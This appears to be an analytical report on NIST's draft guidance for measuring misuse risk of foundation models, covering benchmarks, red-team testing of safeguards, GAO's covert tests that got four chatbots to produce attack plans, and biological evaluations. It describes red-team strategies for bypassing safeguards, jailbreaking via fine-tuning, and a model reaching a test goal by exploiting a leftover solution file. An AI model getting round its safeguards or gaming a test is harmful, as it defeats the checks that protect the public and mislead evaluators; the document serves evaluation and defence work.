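| Physical environment | Real equipment, directly or through a person | A person follows the model's advice in a laboratory |
| Simulated environment | An imitation of a realistic setting | Laboratory work in virtual reality |

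Tests generally become more realistic and more expensive as they move from fixed prompts to real laboratories. Simulation is a compromise when physical experiments would be too expensive. Tests in computer environments are unusually realistic for their cost, because they can run automatically and still closely match how people use some models. This gives cyber evaluators an advantage over biologists, who eventually need someone to do hands-on work.

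The second dimension is the grading method. The simplest method is to compare responses with a known correct answer, but this works only for certain questions. For open-ended work, such as a set of instructions, an expert can use a rubric, a list of criteria, to judge whether the result would be useful to a malicious actor. An AI model can apply the rubric instead, though NIST warns that this can introduce further error. The International Network recommends checking automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample. NIST's remaining method is to check the outcome in the environment, such as whether a program passed its tests or a laboratory procedure worked. These results are harder to dispute, but a model may reach the goal by an unintended shortcut, such as finding a solution file left on the machine.

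The third dimension is whether the model works alone or assists a person. NIST calls a test of a model assisting a person an *uplift study*. It says that for many tasks nobody can neatly separate the person's part from the model's, so only testing them together gives a directly meaningful result. A model that gives excellent advice may still be little help to a novice who does not know what to ask.

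The fourth dimension is the conclusion that evaluators may draw, which depends on how closely the rest of the test resembles real misuse. If the resemblance is close enough, they can draw an *absolute* conclusion about the model's likely effect in the world. Otherwise they should draw only a *relative* one, such as that the model does better than another model or worse than a human expert. NIST's standard for an absolute conclusion is demanding. One of its examples of a test that meets it involves finding and exploiting flaws in real-world software. But NIST elsewhere lists as an open research question how well tests before release predict risks and impacts afterwards.

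The fifth dimension is the task's relation to the actual misuse, for which appendix C has five categories:

- A **close match** is essentially the same task, such as an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system.
- A **safe proxy** needs the same capabilities but removes the danger, as when a model helps somebody make a harmless biological agent with properties similar to those of a dangerous one.
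- A **subtask** is one step of the whole, ideally a particularly difficult one.
- A task that **requires similar capabilities** draws on the same skills, in the judgement of experts, without being part of the misuse itself.
- A **simpler task** is one that experts believe is significantly easier than the misuse.

NIST says weak performance on subtasks can strongly indicate that a model will not do well at the whole task. This is true when the model works alone, because it cannot complete the task if it fails at any necessary step. It is much less true when the model assists a person, who may already know how to do that step and need help only with the others. The threat profile should therefore specify which steps the actor can do without help.

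The category of similar capabilities is the loosest. NIST says that when tasks are only distantly related, developers should use the evidence only where a large error is acceptable. In the first draft, NIST also usefully warned evaluators to allow for the possibility that the real capability exceeds the one they tested, especially when the two differ a lot. Practice 4.1 of the second draft omits this warning.

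### Two tests compared

Two common types of test show how the dimensions work together. In a multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory troubleshooting, the model reads about an experiment that has gone wrong and picks the most likely cause. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model, working alone, tries to break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag".

| Dimension | Multiple-choice troubleshooting | Autonomous capture-the-flag |
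|---|---|---|
| Environment | Question and answer | Computer environment |
| Grading | Known correct answer | Result in the environment: did the model get the flag? |
| Model's role | Works alone, although the misuse would involve advising a person | Works alone |
| Conclusion | Relative | Usually relative; closer to absolute if the software and defences are realistic |
| Relation to misuse | Requires similar capabilities; may also be simpler | Requires similar capabilities; often simpler |

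A troubleshooting score first needs a correction for guessing. With four options, a model that knows nothing will get about 25%. If a model scores 40% and guesses whenever it does not know the answer, the share it really knows, *x*, satisfies:

x + (1 − x) ÷ 4 = 0.40, so x = 0.20

The model can answer only about a fifth of the questions without guessing. If it had good prompts and enough time to reason, this result is some evidence that it would be a poor adviser, because picking the right cause from a list is usually easier than coming up with it. The evidence is weaker if the questions are at expert level, because a novice may need help with much more basic problems, which the model might handle well.

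If a model scored 95% on the benchmark, the developer could conclude that the benchmark has not ruled out the risk and that a more realistic test is needed. The score would not show that the model can get a novice through a laboratory procedure, because the benchmark supplies a clear written description of the problem, whereas a novice has to notice the problem, describe it properly and then carry out the advice by hand. The developer can also compare the score with a proxy model's, provided that neither model has been exposed to the questions.

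Success at a capture-the-flag challenge is stronger evidence of capability. If the model gets the flag without cheating, it has carried out a complete sequence of steps on a working system at least once. But the challenge's designers have usually made sure that there is a way in, and often nobody is defending the system, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-defended company, or how often it would succeed.

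A model may fail a test because a tool crashed or the evaluators stopped the run too soon. Once evaluators have ruled out such causes, repeated failure at challenges much easier than a real attack is good evidence that the model could not carry out the attack alone. It is little evidence of how much the model could help a skilled attacker who uses it for a few steps, because no person took part in the test.

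A developer could not use either result, or any other test of the model alone, to say how much real-world harm the model would cause.

### What the draft on automated benchmarks adds

Practice 4.1 leaves most of the technical detail to evaluators. NIST has since supplied some of it in AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a draft of voluntary guidance which it released in January 2026 for comment until 31 March. The draft is for technical staff who evaluate models or AI agents (systems that use tools and take a series of actions towards a goal). It covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST says automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

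Of the tests in appendix C, AI 800-2 mainly helps with those in which a model works alone and a computer can do the grading. It does not replace laboratory work or uplift studies. For misuse testing, its most useful addition is its advice on test design, which is to balance four principles: comparability between models, resemblance to real use, cost, and performance optimisation (its name for elicitation). These principles can conflict. For example, giving every model the same prompt is meant to make the comparison fair, but one model may do badly simply because the prompt does not suit it. The International Network's guide, which builds on AI 800-2, suggests always grading models in the same way but letting the prompts differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. NIST's companion report, AI 800-3, covers statistical methods for benchmark results.

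Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the main criticism, that benchmarks concentrate on accuracy and neglect reliability. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. Agents often got different results when they repeated a task under identical conditions. They often coped well with technical faults, such as a service that failed to respond, but could fail when somebody reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Most could not predict which tasks they would get right. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks.

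They want NIST to make reliability a separate objective and repeated runs a basic requirement. They think the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also recommend varying the wording of tasks and reporting how results differ from run to run.

Their concern is mostly with businesses that want to rely on an agent, and for them inconsistency is simply a fault. For misuse, it can make a model more dangerous than its average score suggests. Imagine two models that each score 50% on ten tasks. One always solves the same five and never the others. The other has an even chance on every task at each attempt. If an attacker can try each task five times, the consistent model still solves five, but the inconsistent one will solve 9.7 on average:

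10 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 9.7

A single run would not distinguish them. The case for repeated runs is therefore at least as strong in misuse testing as in the commercial settings the Princeton researchers mainly discuss. Unreliability hinders an attacker who gets only one chance or cannot recognise a wrong answer, so evaluators should report the result of each run and use the threat profile to interpret the results.

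The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to recognise behavioural safety as an area of evaluation distinct from capability. AI 800-1 already partly does this for misuse, since it has a separate practice for testing safeguards.

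## How should safeguards be tested by red teams?

A capability evaluation may show that a model could help an attacker, but not whether the attacker could bypass the model's safeguards to get that help. Under practice 4.2 of the guidance, a red team tests those safeguards.

NIST suggests that developers consider testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a finished product. Testing without safeguards helps explain why a red team failed. Suppose a team fails in all 20 attempts with the safeguards on. If the same team succeeds in 15 of 20 attempts with them off, the safeguards probably made the difference. If it still fails every time, the developer has learned almost nothing about the safeguards, because either the model can't do the task or the team doesn't know how to get it to.

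How well a safeguard works also depends on the attacker. In its appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST describes a continuum of safeguards, some of which take much more expertise and money to get around than others. An identity check, for example, might stop a lone amateur but not a government with a supply of false identities. The result of a red-team exercise therefore means little unless the developer says which threat profile the team was imitating.

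A red team also cannot establish that a safeguard is good overall. A filter that blocked every question about biology would defeat most red teams, but it would also block legitimate questions from students and doctors. NIST acknowledges in the cyber appendix that developers may be unable to stop all harmful requests without also blocking some harmless ones. Practice 4.2 does not include a count of wrongly refused requests, so a developer would have to measure that separately.

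### The goal and the team

NIST recommends giving the red team a clearly defined task and a measure of success. Testers who are only asked to make the model misbehave may just collect rude replies. In the earlier example of the fraud gang, a better task would be to use an ordinary customer account to obtain messages that an experienced fraud investigator finds convincing. The investigator's judgement matters because a model may stop refusing and still give a useless answer.

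The measure of success should probably include how long testers take to get round a safeguard. One that takes three weeks to defeat would discourage many more people than one that takes ten minutes, but both would fail a pass-or-fail test.

NIST advises developers to choose red team members for their ability to succeed at the task, considering expertise in the subject, independence from the developer, diversity of perspectives, and freedom from incentives that conflict with the goal. For a biological threat, the team needs somebody who can recognise a useful answer and somebody who is good at attacking models, and these may be different people.

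NIST also recommends giving the red team incentives and accountability for completing the task. Testers paid by the day earn the same whether or not they find anything, and a contractor hoping for more work may not want to embarrass the client just before a launch. A bonus for each confirmed success would be one incentive to try hard.

The testers should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. Otherwise, they may waste time rediscovering weaknesses that attackers have already read about. The developer should also state openly what the testers do not know about the safeguards' design.

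Testers need legal protection because a company's terms of service may forbid the work they have to do. NIST suggests that companies waive those terms and the testers' legal liability, although a company can waive only its own claims, not criminal liability. NIST also recommends that companies publish a promise not to sue outside researchers who look for flaws after release, or restrict their accounts, if they act in good faith, and that companies set up a programme to reward them for the flaws they report.

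### Choosing a proxy task

When attempting the real harm would be dangerous or unethical, a red team may attempt a proxy task instead. NIST says the proxy should be at least as easy as causing the real harm. As with capability tests, failure at a harder proxy would falsely reassure the developer.

NIST says developers should consider both how complex a task is and how much difficulty the safeguards add when they choose one for testing. A proxy task can be simpler than the real one but harder to achieve if the safeguards block it more effectively.

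Suppose a developer chooses a harmless topic, sets its filter to treat that topic as forbidden, and asks the red team to extract instructions about it. Engineers can easily write thousands of training examples about something harmless, so the filter blocks 99% of requests on the proxy topic. They have far fewer examples for the real topic, and there the filter blocks only 90%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in 50 gets through is:

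Proxy topic: 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39

Real topic: 1 − 0.90⁵⁰ = 0.99

The red team will probably fail to get through, although almost any attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed. The developer could look for this problem beforehand by having experts write sample requests on both topics and checking how many the filter blocks. The model would not have to answer the requests.

A proxy task that is too easy can cause a false alarm, and the developer might then needlessly delay a release or strengthen its safeguards.

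### When the attacker has more time

An attacker may have months to work on a model, while a red team may have only a few weeks before release. NIST recommends that developers compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant threat actor, and give the team adequate resources as far as possible. If a gap remains, NIST says developers should consider giving the team more access to the model or making the task easier, for instance by dividing it into parts.

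Here is an invented comparison:

| | Red team | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 3 |
| Time per person | 40 hours | 500 hours |
| Total time | 160 hours | 1,500 hours |
| Access | Customer accounts | Customer accounts |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | Public documents | Public documents, plus anything published after release |

Suppose both groups are equally skilled, and that it takes 500 hours of work on average to find a way past the safeguards. If they are equally likely to find it in any hour, their chance of finding it within *t* hours is:

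1 − e^(−t ÷ 500)

This gives the red team a 27% chance of beating the safeguards and the attackers a 95% chance. Most likely, the red team fails and the developer releases a model whose safeguards the attackers will almost certainly beat.

If the safeguards took only 53 hours to beat on average, the red team would have had a 95% chance of success. Its failure would therefore be good evidence that the average is longer than 53 hours, but very weak evidence that the safeguards would hold for 1,500 hours.

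Giving the team more access could make up the difference. The developer might explain how the filter works and show the team which requests it flags, so that the team learns faster from its mistakes. To have the same chance as the attackers, the team would have to work about nine times as fast (1,500 ÷ 160 = 9.4). NIST gives no method for estimating how much faster extra access makes a team, and the effect surely varies between safeguards. A developer that relies on extra access should therefore explain why it thinks the access was enough.

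Red teams can avoid some of this guesswork by testing each safeguard separately. If a model has trained refusals, a filter and account monitoring, the team can attack each with the other two switched off. A team that cannot get past the filter alone in 160 hours would probably find it even harder to get past all three together. Beating each one separately would not prove that an attacker could beat them all at once, but it would show the developer where to look for weaknesses.

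Giving a red team more time and access cannot fully make up for missing expertise. A team without a chemist may get past every safeguard but not realise that the model's answer is wrong, or it may miss a request that a chemist would have thought of. One of the main difficulties NIST lists in measuring misuse risk is that an organisation may be unable to imitate an attacker's niche expertise, infrastructure or time.

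### Levels of access

NIST recommends considering every level of access that a threat actor might have, from an online interface to the model's code and weights, and finding the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. Each step removes some of the protection:

| Attacker's access | Safeguards still in the way |
|---|---|
| Online interface | Refusals, filters and account monitoring |
| Online interface with a fine-tuning service | Filters and monitoring, but further training may weaken the refusals |
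| The weights | Only what the developer has trained into the model |

NIST warned in its first draft that offering fine-tuning online can significantly limit a developer's options for preventing *jailbreaking*, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A red team that tests only the ordinary chat service would miss this risk.

If the team fails through the interface but succeeds with the weights, the developer of a closed model has to keep the weights from being stolen. A different kind of red team tests this by attacking the company's computer systems, which NIST covers under objective 3. A test through the interface offers little reassurance to a developer that plans to publish its weights.

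### What changed between the drafts

In its first draft, NIST said developers could call misuse unlikely only if they verified that an adequately resourced red team was "unable to misuse the model" or to accomplish a related proxy task. In the second draft, NIST tells developers to evaluate whether such a team can succeed.

The new wording describes measurement better. A red team's failure does not prove that attackers will fail, and the old wording might have encouraged developers to treat it as proof. The suggested documentation now includes how far the team succeeded and what its members think the outcome means.

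The second draft lacks the first draft's clear burden of proof. Under the first draft, a developer following the guidance could not say that misuse was unlikely without having run a serious test. Under the second, it could base that claim on other evidence, such as how well similar safeguards had worked on proxy models. NIST still tells developers to establish evidence that safeguards work before relying on them, but it no longer specifies "reliable evidence", as it did in the first draft.

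NIST also weakened its advice on independence. It originally told developers to rely on outside experts who were meaningfully independent and had no conflicting incentives, but it now treats independence as one of several factors in choosing a team. The new advice is easier to follow, since outside experts can be scarce and expensive, and a company's own staff often know best where its safeguards are weak.

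A red team's independence matters most when it finds no way past the safeguards, because outsiders then have to trust that it tried hard. If the team does find a way through, the developer can reproduce it, regardless of who pays the team. An internal team is therefore fine for finding faults during development, but NIST's first draft was right that developers need independent testers to support a public claim that their safeguards held.

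Some smaller changes affect how long a result remains useful and how well others can check it. The first draft recommended that developers define the period over which a red-team result was meant to apply, and account for any gap between the team and a real attacker when interpreting the result. Practice 4.2 no longer includes either recommendation, although developers can still allow for such gaps through a margin of safety. The recommended documentation also no longer includes a summary of the strategies the team tried. NIST now asks developers to consider whether they would hear about a new weakness before the public does, and how quickly they could fix it.

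### Government tests

Since 2024, the US centre has had access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their public release. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased. The two companies have also worked with the UK government. In a blog post quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic said that government testers can contribute to work on defence mechanisms when they also have machine learning expertise.

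This kind of cooperation lets a developer give testers the access and information that practice 4.2 recommends. But the number of evaluations does not show how many of them tested safeguards, or how many safeguards withstood the tests. To judge that, readers would need to know at least the testers' goal, available time, access and success rate.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested safeguards without the companies' cooperation. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests in spring 2026 of the four most used AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After consulting experts, investigators chose two scenarios, a mass-casualty attack with explosives and an attack on the electrical grid. They randomly assigned each platform to one scenario and tried to obtain information that would help someone plan and carry out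 the attack.

All four platforms produced such information, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted in every test, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators bypassed them each time using common techniques. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and concluded that the plans were viable. However, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reported that site visits revealed errors, including misplaced roads.

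The result is strong evidence that the safeguards were inadequate at the time, because the investigators succeeded quickly using well-known methods. If GAO had failed after 12 hours, that would have been only weak evidence that the platforms were safe, because a determined attacker could have spent far longer.

The tests cannot show how often an attacker would succeed. Investigators tested each platform only once and did not disclose which one produced which result, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). If every platform's safeguards had the same chance *p* of failing within 12 hours, the chance of all four failing would be *p*⁴. That is about 5% when *p* is 47%, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly half to nearly 100%. The tests also cannot be used to rank the four companies.

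Red-team tests show only part of the marginal risk. According to the web summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information was not new, but the platforms assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Their main contribution was therefore speed, which could matter a lot to somebody who would otherwise have given up, but much less to an organised group with time to do its own research.

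GAO released the findings on 18 November 2026, about six months after the tests. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models, and Anthropic said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it, as Mascaro reported. All four companies told GAO they had since taken steps to improve their models and safeguards, according to ABC News. Checking whether those steps worked would require repeating the tests on the current versions.

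## How should chemical and biological capabilities be measured?

In appendix D of the guidance, NIST adapts its general method to chemical and biological misuse, where most tests have to use something safer than the real task. While GAO's investigators could check attack plans by visiting the sites, checking a model's advice on a biological weapon might require laboratory work that could cause the harm the developer is trying to prevent.

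### From threat to test

The developer starts with the people who might misuse the model. NIST distinguishes states, which often have teams of scientists and specialised facilities, from non-state actors, and suggests three non-state profiles:

- An organised violent group with several members, some funding and possibly access to a laboratory.
- An individual with advanced scientific training, such as a PhD in a relevant field.
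- A lone actor or small group with malicious intent but little expertise or money.

Developers consider each actor's scientific experience, available time, access to materials and skill with AI models. NIST says developers mainly need detailed profiles when a model may go beyond what malicious actors can already get. Other developers can usually compare their model with a proxy model instead.

The developer then considers three kinds of barrier that might stop each actor:

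| Barrier | Examples | How a model might lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Lack of hands-on skill, gaps between scientific fields, experiments that fail for unclear reasons | Detailed guidance and troubleshooting |
| Operational | Facilities, equipment, money, time, suppliers' checks on customers | Help with planning, although a model cannot supply a laboratory |
| Motivational | Belief that the task is too hard, fear of being identified, international norms | Making the task look manageable without collaborators |

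Most of the tests in appendix D measure technical barriers. A model's score on questions about failed experiments does not show whether someone could find a laboratory, or whether a confident answer would encourage someone who had nearly given up. NIST's most concrete suggestion for measuring motivation is to record changes in people's confidence during uplift studies.

No developer can test every scenario in depth, so NIST suggests picking a representative set and ranking the scenarios by three factors. The first is severity, or how much harm a successful attack would do. The second is counterfactual effect, or the marginal risk the model adds, which varies between actors. The third is the likelihood that the model will help an actor overcome particular barriers within the period the assessment covers.

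NIST gives no formula for combining these factors, but some invented numbers show why all three matter. Suppose an amateur has a 10% chance of overcoming the technical barriers and a 5% chance of overcoming the operational ones, and that the two are independent. A model then raises the first chance to 50%:

Without the model: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

With the model: 0.50 × 0.05 = 2.5%

The amateur is now five times as likely to succeed, but the operational barriers still keep the chance low. Whether an increase of two percentage points justifies expensive testing depends on how severe the attack would be, and it surely does for an attack that could start a pandemic. A state laboratory that already had a 95% chance of overcoming the technical barriers would gain very little from the same model.

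Companies usually know little about who might attempt a chemical or biological attack, and past attacks are too few to give a reliable baseline. NIST therefore expects government agencies to supply threat profiles and other context. It also suggests structured ways of combining expert opinion, such as the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

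An example table at the end of the appendix links seven kinds of capability to tasks that evaluators could measure. The tasks for laboratory assistance, for instance, include writing step-by-step instructions and troubleshooting experiments. NIST says it may be more useful to arrange such tasks by their place in a threat profile, because this can show where a safeguard would work best.

### Benchmarks, assistant tasks and expert assessment

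Apart from uplift studies, NIST describes three common types of evaluation. The cheapest is the automated benchmark, a standard set of questions that a computer can usually mark. It typically contains hundreds or thousands of questions to cover many topics.

ProtocolQA, a widely used example, is built from published laboratory protocols in which individual steps have been altered or removed. Each question states what would happen if somebody followed the faulty protocol, and the model has to pick the right correction from a list, as the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes.

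A model may be able to answer a multiple-choice question by eliminating implausible options. NIST recommends writing plausible wrong answers and comparing a small sample with open-ended versions of the same questions. OpenAI went further in testing its open-weight gpt-oss models. It rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions as short-answer questions, which made the test harder and more realistic, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

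Even an open-ended question usually describes the problem clearly to the model, but everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* acknowledged in November 2026 that existing benchmarks may miss this ambiguity. The company's new benchmark, BioBasicsBench, tests how well AI agents interpret raw experimental data in 100 routine tasks.

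In an assistant task, the evaluator asks the model for something a person could use, from a small change to a DNA sequence to a complete protocol. Experts then mark the result for accuracy, completeness and feasibility, often giving partial credit, which can be misleading. If a model writes a ten-step protocol for a harmless procedure and gets nine steps right, it might score 90%, but the procedure will still fail if the wrong step is essential. An expert might quickly correct a mistake that a novice might never find. NIST suggests comparing experts' marks with the results of uplift studies to see whether people succeed more often with answers that experts rate highly.

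Expert assessment is more open-ended. Specialists may grade the model's answers, or talk to it freely while posing as a malicious user. They can follow up on a worrying answer and notice problems that no prepared question covers. However, two experts may disagree about how useful an answer is, and a conversation is hard to repeat with another model. NIST recommends a structured format, consistent criteria and a published description of the experts' backgrounds.

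Expert assessment can also reveal limits that a high benchmark score doesn't show. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release in June 2026. The model scored higher than any human expert on each of four knowledge benchmarks, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio's scientists then worked with the model directly. They found that it gave meaningful help even to experts, but that a person still had to make up for its limited judgement and perspective.

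OpenAI tried a more specific exercise with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026. It gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version without safeguards and told them to use short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might. According to passages of OpenAI's safety report quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the experts judged the model weak at combining known concepts into novel threats. The finding is reassuring about that kind of attacker, but two people using deliberately simple prompts could not establish what a skilled scientist might get from the model.

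### What an expert baseline shows

A developer can learn little from a score of 45% on a difficult biology test without knowing how people score on it. NIST recommends giving human experts proper incentives and the tools they would normally use, and says larger groups give more reliable results. Experts who mark answers should generally not know whether a person or a model wrote them. If the model can search the web and the human experts cannot, the comparison will favour the model.

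Whether a model outperforms experts also depends on which human score is used. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience take the open-ended version of ProtocolQA. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports that their median score was 42% and their consensus answers scored 54%. A model scoring 48% would beat the typical expert but not the group. The individual score is probably the better guide to whether a model could replace the expert a lone actor lacks, while the consensus score is more relevant to a group that already has several scientists.

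A human baseline from one test can't be substituted for another's, even when the tests are similar. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions that SecureBio supplied to OpenAI, the average human score was 40%. On the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, the expert baseline is 21.6%. A model that scored 45% on both tests would be slightly above the human average on the first and at more than twice the expert baseline on the second.

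Question format can cause differences of this kind. Somebody guessing has a 25% chance of getting an ordinary four-option question right, but only about a 3% chance (1 ÷ 2⁵) if the question has five statements, any number of which may be true, and they must judge all five correctly.

Tools can raise a model's score considerably. NIST reports that in pilot studies by the US and UK AI safety institutes, models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could run code and use bioinformatics software. Since a real user could have the same software, a test without it may understate the risk. Web search is trickier to include in a test because the model may find the answers online. When OpenAI allowed browsing in its virology test, it blocked certain sites and checked the records for cheating.

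Refusals can also make a score misleadingly low. SecureBio found that two models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its benchmarks. Suppose a model refuses 60 questions out of 100 and gets 30 of the other 40 right. Its raw score is 30%, but its score on the questions it answered is 75%. If it had answered all 100, it could have scored anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on how many of the other 60 it got right. Testing a version that does not refuse is therefore better than correcting the score afterwards.

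SecureBio measures refusals separately with BioTIER, a test that contains both dangerous and harmless requests. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and responded correctly to 99% of the safe ones. The 99% figure accounts for wrongly refused requests, which practice 4.2 of the guidance does not ask developers to count.

### Safe substitutes for dangerous experiments

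NIST says that laboratory work that closely resembles the misuse typically gives the most reliable evidence of what a model can do. But because this work is expensive, needs special facilities and expertise, and raises safety and security concerns, NIST encourages developers to use substitutes, such as making a harmless virus.

A substitute task may be easier or harder than the dangerous task it stands in for. Scientists may have published much more advice about a harmless organism than about a dangerous one, so a model's success with the harmless one might lead evaluators to overestimate the danger. NIST recommends asking scientific and national security experts how closely the tasks correspond, recording the assumptions, and using several substitutes.

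The appendix says that organisations "typically find it valuable" to use safe proxies for work on dangerous agents. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research centre on pandemics and biological threats, wants stronger wording. In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), its comment on the second draft, the centre asks NIST to recommend outright that developers do not carry out close-match evaluations on pathogens.

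Its reasons are that the work could cause an accident and could produce instructions that somebody later misuses. In response to the first draft, the centre had also warned that developers might feel pressure from the guidance to run dangerous experiments to confirm their red teams' findings.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is right that NIST's wording should be firmer. Substitutes leave some uncertainty, and a developer may want better evidence before restricting a useful model, but that is a weak reason to make a dangerous pathogen. If safe tests suggest that a model could help with misuse, the developer can add safeguards or limit access without confirming the result on a dangerous pathogen. NIST itself advises developers to err on the side of caution when biological results conflict. The change would also require very little of developers, since NIST already directs them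 to safer tests in the appendix.

Simulation can remove more of the danger. To test GPT-6.2 Astra, the company Sequitur Research simulated several weeks of laboratory work on three harmless organisms. Turner reports that the model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. But OpenAI said it did not yet have a threshold for a worrying result. Without one, the test can show that one model does better than another, but not whether either is too dangerous to release.

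### Do cheap tests still rule anything out?

In practice 4.1 of the guidance, NIST recommends starting with tests that need few resources, because they may show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. But in appendix D, it warns that tasks simpler than the misuse often have "limited utility", since the best models often match human experts on them. In January 2025, NIST supported this warning by citing OpenAI's report on its o1 model and two government evaluations, one of o1 and one of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

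Later results mostly support the warning:

| Model | Test | Result compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss models, August 2025 | Virology troubleshooting | Above the average of 40% |
| gpt-oss models, August 2025 | Open-ended ProtocolQA | Below the median of 42% |
| Code World Model | Virology and human pathogens tests | Roughly equal |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Four SecureBio knowledge benchmarks | Above every individual expert |
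| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Virology Capabilities Test | About 61%, against 21.6% |

In 2025, results on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA were still somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's o3, the best model in the comparison, scored below the typical expert. By late 2026, the leading models scored far above experts on SecureBio's benchmarks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also gives a score of about 61% on a revised virology test that makes shortcuts harder, so clever guessing probably does not explain the result.

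The Code World Model's result poses a bigger problem for practice 4.1. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that the model did no better than other open models but roughly matched the experts, so the tests could not rule out misuse risk even for this model.

Writing harder questions is of limited help. SecureBio's World-Class Bio covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it. A test this hard can show which of two strong models knows more, but a low score would be little reassurance, because an amateur needs help with much more basic problems.

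The scientists who worked with GPT-5.6 Sol found that a high score does not prove danger either. For strong models, biological benchmarks are now mainly useful for comparing one model with another. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test but lower on tests of molecular biology and specialised knowledge. SecureBio concluded that there was no distinct jump in biological capability. As with any proxy model, the comparison is useful only if somebody knows how much GPT-6 Astra helps people in practice.

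Practice 4.1 and appendix D are compatible, because a benchmark can show that a very weak model lacks dangerous capabilities. But a leading developer should expect its model to score well, and should book laboratory space and recruit participants before the benchmark results arrive.

Some newer tests avoid the problem of published answers. In OpenAI's Bio-Probe, according to Turner, the model predicts whether experiments will support particular hypotheses and is scored against 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public. The model cannot have memorized these results, but with only 21 of them it could score well by chance. If the predictions were yes-or-no guesses, tossing a coin would get 14 or more right about 9% of the time.

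Chemistry gets much less attention than biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight evaluations under the heading "Biological and Chemical" for a model that the company also tests on medicinal chemistry. Judging by their titles, all eight are about biology or laboratory troubleshooting. A developer following appendix D, which covers both subjects, would have to find or write separate chemical tests.

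### General models that design proteins

Appendix D leaves specialised biological models to other evaluation methods. NIST says that new capabilities, "especially in biodesign", are hard to assess when there is no baseline or safe laboratory test.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security objected in both of its comments to the omission of specialised models. Its first comment, *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, argues that the largest biological models already meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model. One example is ESM3, a protein model with up to 98 billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on data from 2.78 billion proteins. The argument is strongest on size and training method, but it is more debatable whether a model that works only with proteins is "applicable across a wide range of contexts".

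The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also explains why design models need different tests from chatbots. An expert can judge a chatbot's description of a known danger by reading it, but may be unable to tell whether a newly designed sequence would be harmful, and finding out could require an experiment. A red team might also create dangerous information that nobody had before. The centre recommends safe proxies here too, such as testing whether a model can design something harmless.

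In November 2026, OpenAI reported that general-purpose models could do some of this design work. According to its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, GPT-6 models used reasoning and code to design protein structures and sequences, and laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five target proteins. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) gives the details in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). GPT-6.2 designed the structures of small proteins, and specialised models then supplied the sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%.

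Those percentages come from separate experiments, so they are only roughly comparable. The 10.9% is also for GPT-6.2 working with specialised models, not alone. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on a computer-based benchmark called MotifBench. It also reports that 43.7% of the designs from a newer internal OpenAI model met the benchmark's requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. Laboratory tests have not yet confirmed the internal model's result.

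These results weaken an exception in appendix D. NIST warned there that simple tests had become less useful, but said this was less true of designing agents and testing them by computer. Given the GPT-6 results, a developer can no longer safely assume that its general model would do badly at design. The results do not show that GPT-6 models could design a biological weapon, because designing a protein that binds to a target falls far short of that.

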